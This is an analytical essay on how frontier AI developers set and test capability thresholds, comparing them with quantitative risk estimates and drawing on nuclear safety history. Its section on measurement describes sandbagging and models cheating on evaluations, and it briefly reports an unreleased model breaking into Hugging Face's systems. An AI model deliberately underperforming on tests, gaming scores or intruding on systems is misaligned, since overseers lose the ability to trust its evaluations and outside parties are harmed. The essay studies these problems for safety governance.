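Setting a capability threshold starts with a scenario. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two ways to find one. Analysts can begin with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and look for the points where a model would help. Or they can begin with something models are getting good at and ask who could misuse it. Good analysts usually do both. The scenario should involve severe harm, and the model should add something that search engines and other existing tools don't. The route to the harm has to be credible but can be unlikely, so nobody has to estimate a probability at this stage.

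Next, the developer looks for the barrier that stops most people today. In the four-step attack described earlier, groups without the model have a 10%, 20%, 25% and 20% chance of completing the respective steps, or a 0.1% chance of completing all four. A model that made the 10% step certain would raise the overall chance tenfold, to 1%, while one that made the 25% step certain would raise it only fourfold, to 0.4%. The most worrying ability is therefore helping with the hardest step, provided a model can help with it at all.

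Developers can base a threshold on the wrong barrier to misuse. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on "tacit knowledge" as a barrier, meaning practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions. If a developer assumes that a lack of hands-on skill will stop nearly everyone, it may dismiss the risk from a model that supplies everything else. The trial with 153 novices gives that assumption some support, but only for beginners using mid-2025 models.

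The developer then has to write the ability down as a threshold. Koessler and colleagues suggested using a risk threshold to help set it. In the invented example, the risk limit is half a percentage point a year and five groups use the model, so each group's chance of success may rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the model helps only with the first step, the chance of completing that step may at most double, from 10% to 20%. The threshold could read: "With the model, at least 20% of novices complete the first step, compared with 10% of those without AI." This is specific enough for two assessors with the same trial results to agree on whether the model has reached it.

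But the threshold still depends on the assumption that five groups would use the model. If ten would, the same calculation puts the threshold at 15%. The developer guessed the number of attackers once, when writing the rule, and people who apply the rule later may not realise that it contains a guess.

To find out whether a model has reached the threshold, the developer can begin with cheap tests, such as basic written questions on the subject. A model that fails these probably doesn't need an eight-week laboratory trial, unless the testers didn't elicit its full capability. If the model does well, the developer can move on to more realistic tasks, and then to a trial with people.

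The developer also needs a margin, because tests are imprecise. Suppose 100 novices try the first step with a model that gives them a true success rate of exactly 20%. If the developer acts only when 20 or more of them succeed, it has a 46% chance of wrongly clearing the model. If it acts when 15 or more succeed, that chance drops to 8%, but it will also wrongly flag about 7% of models that don't help at all.

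A margin also has to cover progress between tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Scores rose by about 16 points a month, so a 20-point margin would have lasted about five weeks. OpenAI responded by planning as though every new model could reach "High", the lower of its two capability levels.

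Anthropic's first policy set this margin as a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which counts improvements in algorithms as well as additional computation. Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required only that a model without stronger safeguards be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

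Finally, the developer attaches safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes two thresholds, applied in sequence. When a model reaches the capability threshold, the developer has to examine whether it can release the model safely with safeguards in place. The second threshold, the test for release, is a limit on residual risk, usually stated in words.

Safeguards also have to be switched on, and even a perfect capability test can't ensure that they are. Anthropic introduced classifiers in May 2025 to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 they didn't cover some contractors' use of its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere, according to a Benzinga report carried by Webull.

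### Where the current rules mention likelihood

Three leading developers and the EU's code of practice use capability thresholds. All four still refer to likelihood when they describe what safeguards must achieve or how much harm a capability could cause, but none gives a maximum probability.

| | What the thresholds describe | Wording on likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Abilities in chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research | People must not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm |
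| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels" | "Additional expected harm" at severe scale |
| EU code of practice | Tiers of risk, defined by capability | Developers estimate probability and severity, in numbers or in words |

Google DeepMind's phrase, from the September 2025 version of its framework, implies a calculation, but the framework doesn't specify how much expected harm is too much. The EU code, published in July 2025, goes furthest in calling for an estimate. It also requires measurable tiers and a safety margin, but leaves developers to choose the acceptable level of risk.

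Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds on chemical and biological weapons. For the less demanding one, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe. An increase from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, as in Righetti's estimate, would surely be significant, but the policy gives no way to decide whether an increase from 0.15% to 0.2% would be.

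The argument is also a recommendation to the whole industry rather than a promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks every developer should do. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead over competitors and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic made the change because it thinks that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace. That may be right, but the change means that reaching a threshold no longer has a fixed consequence.

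Google's framework had a similar qualification when the Frontier Model Forum described it in June 2025. The company could relax its security if a model was not meaningfully more capable than widely available models that had not demonstrably caused severe harm.

Adding a number to a threshold doesn't always make it clear. One way to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for AI to double the rate of progress. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubled progress means two years' growth in one, or an 81-fold increase. Readers weren't sure whether the doubling applied to progress or to researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified the wording in April 2026. It revised the threshold again in July to specify that a model would not reach it if AI was speeding up research but overall progress was not accelerating.

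These documents change often. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, seems to be the latest. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) said the rewrite had already begun. OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement as of early October, so the 2025 text still applies.

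Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, explaining its reasoning about the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic says on its website that the reports "quantify risk". The second, published on 14 August 2026 and covering the period to 15 July, rated the risk from both kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty about novel ones. A regulator couldn't tell from that rating whether the risk was below a limit of half a percentage point.

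### From the text of a threshold to a verdict on GPT-6 Astra

Turning a written capability threshold into a test can take a lot of interpretation, as OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity shows. A model meets this threshold if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of all levels of severity in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on those flaws. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

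The parts of the first route vary in how easy they are to check:

| Part of the threshold | What a tester can observe | What the tester has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks on unknown flaws | Whether the attack succeeds | Whether the flaw was really unknown |
| Well-defended, real critical systems | Results on test systems | Whether those systems are as hard to attack as a power company's |
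| Many systems | The number attacked | How many are "many" |
| No human intervention | What people did during the test | Whether setting up the model's tools counts |

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on the forum GreaterWrong, says that the cyber threshold for High sounds vague and the one for Critical sounds "extremely high". It also objects that OpenAI doesn't make clear how much assurance its safeguards against misuse must provide.

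On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at High. OpenAI immediately tightened security, paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new standard, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

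On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model did meet the threshold. It was the first OpenAI model to do so. Two days later OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra.

Results published with the release help explain the verdict. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which reproduces OpenAI's figures, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88% of the tasks at the first attempt and Sol solved 55.9%. OpenAI measured the highest cyber scores without the safeguards that ordinary users face, so the capability verdict does not depend on those safeguards.

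None of these scores directly shows whether a model has reached the threshold. A model that scores 42.4% on ExploitGym might be able to attack many critical systems or very few, depending on how the tasks compare with real targets, which the experts had to judge.

The declaration also describes the threshold more loosely than the framework does. It states that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". The framework specifies "critical" systems, attacks at all levels of severity, and no human intervention. A model that needed a person to step in twice a day could therefore meet the declaration's standard for autonomy but not the framework's. OpenAI may have been writing for a general audience. But if it applied the looser wording as its standard, a model could reach Critical sooner than the framework implies, which would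 err on the side of caution.

OpenAI applied the safeguards before reaching a final verdict, so the gap between the two announcements matters less than it might seem. "Cannot rule out" is a kind of margin, defined by the strength of the evidence instead of a test score. An assessor who thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is over the threshold can't rule it out, but might want to be 90% sure before declaring that it is. By acting at the lower level of confidence, OpenAI accepted delays to models that might have turned out to be below the threshold.

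OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in part of the company's training and estimates that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. It attributes the slowdown to both the Astra finding and a separate incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits on Astra would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing software flaws.

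OpenAI still hadn't published a probability that anyone would use Astra to cause a disaster. Its *Safety overview* (2026) presents the designation as a statement about what the model can do with the right tools and access, and as the reason for stronger protections. OpenAI could make that designation without knowing how many criminals wanted to attack a power grid.

### Anthropic's verdict on Claude Opus 5.5

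In September 2026 Anthropic found that its new model, Claude Opus 5.5, had reached the first of its two thresholds on chemical and biological weapons but not the second. The thresholds differ in who gets help and with what:

| | First threshold | Second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Already known | Novel |
| Who gets the help | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
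| What the model does | Helps them "significantly" to obtain and use the weapon | Replaces one of the few hundred specialists whom the team would otherwise need |
| Possible harm | Catastrophic | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic reached its finding on the first threshold gradually, over more than a year. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training, so it applied stronger protections as a precaution. By April 2026, according to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary, Anthropic thought that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold. The model could combine knowledge from different fields and give specific information that saved even experts a lot of time.

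Those observations show that the model is useful to experts, but the threshold is whether it significantly helps *novices*. Someone therefore had to judge how far the help would carry over from experts to novices. The decision to apply safeguards didn't depend heavily on that judgment, since they were already in place. For a developer with no safeguards ready, the decision to release a model could depend on the same uncertain judgment.

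The second threshold is even harder to test, because a direct test would mean asking a well-funded team to develop a new weapon with a model's help, which no responsible developer would do. Anthropic has to rely on substitutes, such as the written plans that biology PhDs made with Mythos Preview's help. Those plans had critical shortcomings, which is reasonable evidence that Mythos Preview couldn't replace a leading specialist. It is weaker evidence about what a team could do with a newer model, several years, and a laboratory in which to correct its mistakes.

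In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The May 2026 version covers models that could replace scarce human expertise, which Anthropic regards as the main barrier today. Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to better match the scenario it worries about. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the new wording excludes other ways in which a model could help. For instance, a model that let a team with one specialist work ten times as fast would not replace that specialist, but it could make an attack more likely. The new wording is easier to apply because it names a barrier, but a model could fall short of the threshold and still be dangerous in another way.

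Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision in each Risk Report. The policy requires outside review only when a report both covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out important information. A finding about chemical or biological weapons doesn't trigger a review, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one.

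Reviews can affect what a developer publishes. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, then wrote a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to change the published text. It advised readers to rely on the first version, which assessed the report as Anthropic originally submitted it.

### How hard is capability to measure?

People often defend capability thresholds because capability is easier to measure than risk. Measuring capability still isn't easy, and some of the difficulties are growing as models improve.

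One problem is saturation, which affects newer tests as well as Cybench. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% on a version of the benchmark dated June to August 2026. An assessor who saw only the first score could not tell where Astra's ability ended.

Another is that scores depend on how hard the testers try. Given four attempts at each SRE-Bench task instead of one, Astra went from 88% to 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 55.9% to 68.7%. If Sol's attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success on every task, four would have taken it to about 96%:

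$$1-(1-0.559)^4 \approx 0.96$$

The much lower actual figure suggests that Sol kept failing the same tasks. Testers therefore can't infer from a single attempt what a patient attacker would achieve, and have to run the extra attempts.

Testers also sometimes fail to draw out what a model can do, which the field calls under-elicitation. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, though it thought the effect was probably small. A low score only shows what a model did under one set of conditions, and an attacker may find conditions that draw out more.

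A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose a model can solve 80% of a set of dangerous tasks, but it recognises half of them as tests and deliberately fails those. It scores 40%, and so might stay under a threshold set at 50%. This is called sandbagging. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI listed sandbagging among its "Research Categories", which The Decoder describes as areas where understanding or testing methods are inadequate. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

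Cheating can inflate a model's score. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is two hours if the model completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. In June 2026, its result for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. The estimate is lower if those runs count as failures than if they count as successes. If a threshold were set at 40 hours, a working week, whether the model had reached it would depend entirely on the scoring rule.

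How to score a run in which the model cheats may depend on the ability being measured. A model that finds the answer key instead of solving a problem hasn't shown that it can solve the problem, so it makes sense to count the run as a failure when the threshold is for research ability. But if the threshold is for hacking, getting round the rules of a test may be the sort of ability the developer is worried about.

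In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for AI research that it used at the time, but it acknowledged that this conclusion depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". By then it had started writing separate reports on the risk of sabotage by its strongest models, so that it didn't have to rely only on its judgment of their capabilities.

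### What better tests can fix

A developer can deal with several of these difficulties by spending more time and money. It can replace a saturated benchmark, give the model more attempts and better tools, and reward outside testers for finding abilities that its staff missed. It can publish its rule for scoring cheating before the test begins, then report the results under other rules as well. It can clarify a vague threshold, for example by defining "many" systems as ten and listing the kinds that count.

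Larger trials reduce statistical error at a predictable rate. To estimate a success rate of about 20% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, a developer needs

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.2\times 0.8}{0.05^2}\approx 246$$

volunteers. It took 247 years without an epidemic to tell yearly risks of 0.3% and 1.5% apart at odds of 20 to 1. The two numbers are close by coincidence, but a developer can recruit 246 people in a few months, and there is no way to get 247 years of evidence about attacks any faster. It can also test the same model twice under the same conditions, while next year's attackers will face different models and different defences.

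Even better tests will leave some uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Nobody can safely run the full test for novel weapons, so experts will still have to infer what a team could do from its performance on harmless tasks. Developers also have to keep replacing the tests, because new models may saturate a benchmark within weeks even if it took six months to build.

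Sandbagging is the difficulty most like those in estimating risk, because measurement can change the result. A model that recognises a test may deliberately do worse on it, just as an attacker who reads a risk assessment may change plans. But the developer has access to the model, so it can disguise a test as ordinary work, look for signs of recognition in the model's reasoning, and train a copy on similar tasks to see whether the copy's score suddenly jumps. The developer can't run these checks on attackers it doesn't know about.

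## When should estimated risk decide?

Because a developer can test its own model but not unknown attackers, Koessler and colleagues advise companies to decide mostly by capability for now. Their argument has four premises:

1. A safety limit should apply to what society cares about, which is the likelihood and severity of harm.
2. Estimates of that risk are still highly unreliable for frontier AI.
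3. Capability is a major factor in the risk, and the results of capability tests are much less uncertain.
4. The more a decision depends on an estimate, the more reliable the estimate has to be.

They conclude that a risk estimate should influence where a company sets its capability thresholds and whether it releases a model, but shouldn't settle either question alone. For example, a company might estimate that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk, but keep the threshold because it has good reasons to distrust the estimate. This gives companies a lot of discretion, and they are most likely to distrust the estimates that would cost them money.

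The Frontier Model Forum takes a similar position. It thinks risk thresholds are most directly linked to effects on society, but calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise" while risk remains hard to estimate. It also describes a hybrid, the outcome-based threshold, and cites Meta's policy as an example. The developer lists outcomes it considers intolerable and scenarios that could produce them, then tests whether its model would "uniquely" enable any of the scenarios. The developer doesn't have to estimate a probability, but if two companies' models could each enable the same scenario, neither would cross the threshold, because neither would enable it uniquely.

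The premise about capability tests is true, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. No matter how precisely a trial measures what novices can do with a model's help, somebody still has to decide how much capability is too much.

### The guess inside a capability threshold

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that capability thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect the threat landscape. Koessler and colleagues partly agree. They criticise companies for asking whether a capability could cause large-scale harm without asking how likely that is, and warn that this can make capability thresholds too strict.

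Choosing a capability threshold requires an assumption about likelihood. In the earlier example, with a risk limit of half a percentage point a year and five groups a year using the model, the threshold was 20% of novices completing the first step, compared with 10% without AI. If 50 groups a year would use the model, each group's chance of success can rise by only 0.01 percentage points within the same limit, and the threshold falls to 11%. Distinguishing 11% from 10% would take a trial with almost 15,000 people in each arm. If only one group every two years would use the model, the model would meet the risk limit even if every novice completed the step. A tenfold error in the number of attackers can therefore produce a threshold that is impractical to test, or remove the need for one.

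The best reply is that guessing once, in public and in advance, is better than guessing at every release. A common capability threshold gives equally capable models the same verdict, whereas developers making their own estimates can reach opposite ones. It also prevents anyone from changing the guess to save a particular launch. But a wrong guess affects every model until somebody corrects the rule, so a capability threshold should come with the number of attackers it assumes and a date for reviewing that number.

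### Safeguards and release conditions

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, argues that a developer can't tell from capability tests whether its safeguards are proportionate to the threat. The developer could measure the safeguards directly, for instance by requiring that no more than 1% of attempts to get round the model's refusals succeed. But whether 1% is low enough depends on how many attempts attackers make, which is unknown. If they make 20 a year, about one succeeds every five years, and if they make 2,000, about 20 succeed every year.

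A risk model shows that the developer needs an estimate of the number of attempts but doesn't supply one. The developer could instead design its safeguards for the highest number of attempts it finds plausible. This costs more than necessary if few people try, but it doesn't require a best estimate.

Capability also leaves out how a developer releases its model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the harm that AI adds by a factor for the type of access. The factor is 1 when anyone can use the model through the developer's servers, lower when access is restricted, and possibly higher when the weights are open. Suppose a model available to the public would add $10 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime, and the factors are 0.2 for vetted customers and 3 for open weights:

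| Release | Added damage a year | Within a limit of $5 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted customers only | $2 billion | Yes |
| Public access through the developer | $10 billion | No |
| Open weights | $30 billion | No |

The model's capability is the same in all three rows. SaferAI has acknowledged that thresholds should pair capabilities with deployment conditions, but it left this for later versions of its framework to keep the first one simple. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) likewise argues that thresholds become more specific and easier to quantify when they combine several elements.

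A capability rule can handle different kinds of release by requiring different safeguards for each, but it handles changes in the outside world less well. For example, if hospitals fix the flaws that a model can exploit, the risk falls while the model's score on an old test stays the same.

### The cost of waiting for better estimates

Relying on capability limits "for now" could easily become permanent, because good risk estimates are expensive and a company has little reason to pay for them if no decision depends on the result. With the method in SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts with a rare combination of skills.

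Some of the evidence may also disappear. Jackson and colleagues expect that as attackers adopt AI, it will become harder to tell what they could have done without it. Estimates of uplift will then lack a reliable baseline unless researchers run trials in which some participants have no AI.

Koessler and colleagues want companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds now, and want companies and regulators to invest in better methods and gather data on near misses and smaller harms. Encouragement alone is a weak incentive, but a regulator can require an estimate without letting it determine whether a model is released. Developers then have less reason to push the estimate down, because they can't use a low number to get permission for a release. The EU's code of practice already calls for risk modelling with "state of the art" methods, although Jackson and colleagues find no consensus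 on what those are.

### How accurate does an estimate have to be?

How accurate an estimate must be depends on its use. Jackson and colleagues point out that the same risk model can be good enough for one purpose but not for another.

Ranking safeguards against the same attack is one of the least demanding uses of a risk estimate. In the first invented example, the model adds one percentage point a year. Blocking four of the five groups that use it would cut this to 0.2 points, and halving the help it gives to every group would cut it to 0.5. If there are ten times as many groups, both results are ten times larger, at 2 and 5 points, so blocking groups is still the better choice. For the same reason, two risk models can disagree widely about yearly damage and still agree on which safeguard is best. Jackson and colleagues think such agreement may matter more for decisions than an accurate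 total.

The error doesn't cancel when a developer compares a safeguard against biological attacks with one against cyberattacks, because the developer may have overestimated one kind of attacker and underestimated the other. This makes it harder to divide safety spending consistently between different kinds of risk, which is one of the benefits Koessler and colleagues hope for.

Estimates can also help locate disagreements, even if the total is wrong. Murray's Cybench pilot revealed that the experts disagreed about whether competition puzzles resemble real malware development. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends finding the disagreements that most affect the result and directing further research at them.

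An estimate has to be roughly right to help set a capability threshold. If the number of groups might be five or ten, the threshold in the example is 20% or 15%, and a developer can choose the stricter figure. If the number might be anywhere from one every two years to 50 a year, the estimate offers almost no guidance, and the developer has to rely on expert judgment instead.

An estimate can also trigger a closer look. Koessler and colleagues suggest that exceeding a risk threshold could oblige a company to run more tests, perhaps with outside evaluators, or to tell its board or the regulator, who might have the power to veto the release. If estimates can be up to ten times too low, a regulator that reviews every model with an estimate above 0.05 percentage points will review every model whose true contribution is above the limit of 0.5. It will also review many harmless models, but a false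 alarm would mean a few weeks of work rather than a blocked release.

Permitting or blocking a release requires a much more precise estimate. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, it can show whether a model meets a limit of 0.5 points only if the estimate is below 0.05 points or above 5. Righetti estimates an increase of one point in his AI scenario, with a range from 0.1 to 10, which is about this much uncertainty.

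A low risk estimate is also weaker evidence for releasing a model than a high one is for holding it back, provided the estimates are sound for the scenarios they cover. Participants in the workshop noted that many current methods in effect produce lower bounds, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. If the scenarios in a risk model add 0.8 points, the total exceeds the half-point limit regardless of what the analysts left out. If they add 0.3 points, the missing scenarios could still take the total over the limit.

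SaferAI's method gives no figure for total risk, a limitation its authors acknowledge. Anyone comparing a modelled attack with an overall limit therefore has to know what share of the total risk that attack represents. If the share is assumed to be a fifth, an overall limit of half a point becomes a limit of 0.1 points for that attack. But if the share is actually a tenth, a model that adds 0.1 points through that attack adds a full point overall, twice the limit.

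| Use of the estimate | What it has to get right | Effect of a tenfold error in the number of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking safeguards against one attack | The order | None, if it affects all the options equally |
| Finding disagreements | Which factors people dispute | Little |
| Setting a capability threshold | The rough size of the risk | Can make the threshold untestable or unnecessary |
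| Alerting a board or regulator | Whether the risk might be too high | False alarms, or missed cases if the trigger has no margin |
| Permitting or blocking a release | Which side of the limit the risk is on | Can reverse the decision |

### Twenty years of nuclear risk assessment

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also had to decide how far to trust a new kind of estimate. According to Touzet and colleagues, its 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first to apply a probabilistic approach systematically to nuclear accidents. The study combined event trees, the branching diagrams that DHS later used to assess terrorism risk, with fault trees, which work backwards from the failure of a safety system to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Engineers could then calculate the probability of an accident from the probabilities of smaller failures.

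In 1978 a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis told the NRC that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The group couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC announced that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a series of equipment failures and human errors. Touzet and colleagues write that traditional analysis had struggled to predict this kind of accident, while the new methods suited it well. The accident was a good reason to use the methods to look for dangerous combinations of faults, but it was weak evidence about the study's total, because a single accident is compatible with a wide range of yearly probabilities.

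The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued provisional safety goals in 1983 and final ones in 1986. *Affirmative safety* (2024) gives two figures that US regulators use, a limit of 0.1% on the risk of death and less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years. The 0.1% is a share of the risk that people already face from other accidents. If someone living near a reactor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, the reactor may add no more than 1 in 2 million to that chance.

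The NRC uses its goals to judge whether nuclear plants in general need new safety requirements. Koessler and colleagues cite this as an example of using a risk threshold indirectly, as they recommend for AI. In 1995, twenty years after the Reactor Safety Study, the NRC adopted a policy of using probabilistic assessment more widely, as far as methods and data allowed. Even then, the assessments were only to complement its older rules.

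Those older rules are deterministic, meaning they test a plant against fixed accidents regardless of how likely those accidents are. For example, an operator has to assume that the reactor suddenly loses its coolant and the most important backup fails at the same time, then show that the core stays undamaged. Capability thresholds work similarly, since evaluators assume that a malicious novice exists and test what the model would do for that person. If the analogy holds, capability thresholds will remain useful even when risk estimates are good.

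Touzet and colleagues found a mixture of deterministic and probabilistic methods in all five industries they examined. An aircraft must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. The US Navy's submarine safety programme doesn't accept probabilistic estimates as grounds for certification, because nobody can verify them, but submarine engineers use such estimates to study new hazards, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries.

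Touzet and colleagues think the probability of the most severe harms must be zero, so they want AI developers to give deterministic guarantees against them. They concede that no one can currently provide such guarantees, because developers don't design a model's behaviour part by part and can't list everything it might do. Until that changes, a strict zero-probability rule would block every model capable of contributing to such a harm.

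### What misuse estimates lack

If 100 reactors exactly met the target for core damage, they would have about one such accident a century, so the NRC could never have checked its estimates by counting accidents. But it could check parts of the estimates, such as how often pumps fail. A reactor's design also changes slowly, and inspectors can examine the plant and its records. The NRC's experience is encouraging for AI because it means estimates can become useful without a history of catastrophes.

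Deliberate misuse, however, lacks most of these conditions. Suppose a plant has two independent safety systems, each down 1% of the time. Both are down at once only 0.01% of the time. But an attacker who can tell when one is down, and strikes then, has a 1% chance of finding the other down too, which is 100 times higher.

Factors in an AI risk model also tend to be correlated. Jackson and colleagues note that an AI model good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so one surprisingly capable model can raise the chance of success at several steps. Most current risk models treat the factors as independent. Modelling the correlations properly is hard, since ten factors form 45 pairs. Analysts also have no fixed design to study, because developers keep releasing new models and people keep finding new uses for them.

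Developers and regulators can still copy some of what made nuclear estimates usable. They can report incidents and near misses, give inspectors access, and submit their estimates to critics as independent as the Lewis group.

### Conditions for giving estimates more weight

Koessler and colleagues think decisions can rely more on risk thresholds if estimates improve, but there seems to be no published test of how much improvement is enough. The five conditions below are a proposal that combines the evidence and arguments so far, not an established standard. An outsider could check each of them:

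1. The estimators publish 90% ranges for 30 results that someone will soon measure, and no more than six results fall outside their ranges.
2. Two teams that share no experts or drafts answer the same question from the same evidence, and their estimates of each main factor differ by less than a factor of three.
3. Developers and governments have pooled their records of attempted misuse, and the remaining uncertainty about the number of attempts is too small to reverse the verdict by itself.
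4. Outside reviewers who are paid to look for missing scenarios don't find enough additional risk to change the verdict.
5. The whole 90% range of the final estimate lies on one side of the limit.

The forecasting test can distinguish careful estimators from overconfident ones fairly quickly. If a team's ranges really have a 90% chance of containing each result, and the results are independent, the team has about a 3% chance of failing. A team whose ranges contain the result 60% of the time has about a 2% chance of passing.

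There are already suitable results to forecast. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes registering predictions before running trials that measure how much AI helps attackers. It also reports that one of SaferAI's risk models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI models reach top scores on BountyBench. The rise should be large enough for security companies to notice, though other changes in AI or in defences could also cause such a rise.

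A good forecasting record and agreement between teams would justify using an estimate to help set capability thresholds. All five conditions should hold before an estimate can permit a release that a capability rule would otherwise stop. Until then, a high estimate could lead to stricter safeguards, but a low one shouldn't exempt a model from a capability threshold. Regulators could still consider low estimates when they next review the thresholds, so that an overly strict threshold doesn't stay in force indefinitely.

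The extra weight should also be reversible. Touzet and colleagues warn that risk modelling may become less effective as AI improves, if models reach the top of every benchmark or deliberately underperform. A team that forecast the effects of 2026 models well may do badly with 2028 models, so only recent forecasts should count.

Cybercrime will probably meet the conditions before bioterrorism does, because attacks happen every day and leave victims who can report them. But even the current cost of cybercrime is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the other inputs to their cyber calculation themselves, for illustration, and they state that the calculation doesn't determine whether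 a developer should release a model.

For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support any numerical estimate. Better laboratory trials will improve the capability part of the estimate, but the number of people who will attempt an attack may stay too uncertain for an estimate to meet the conditions. Capability thresholds would then have to remain the main basis for decisions about biological risk.
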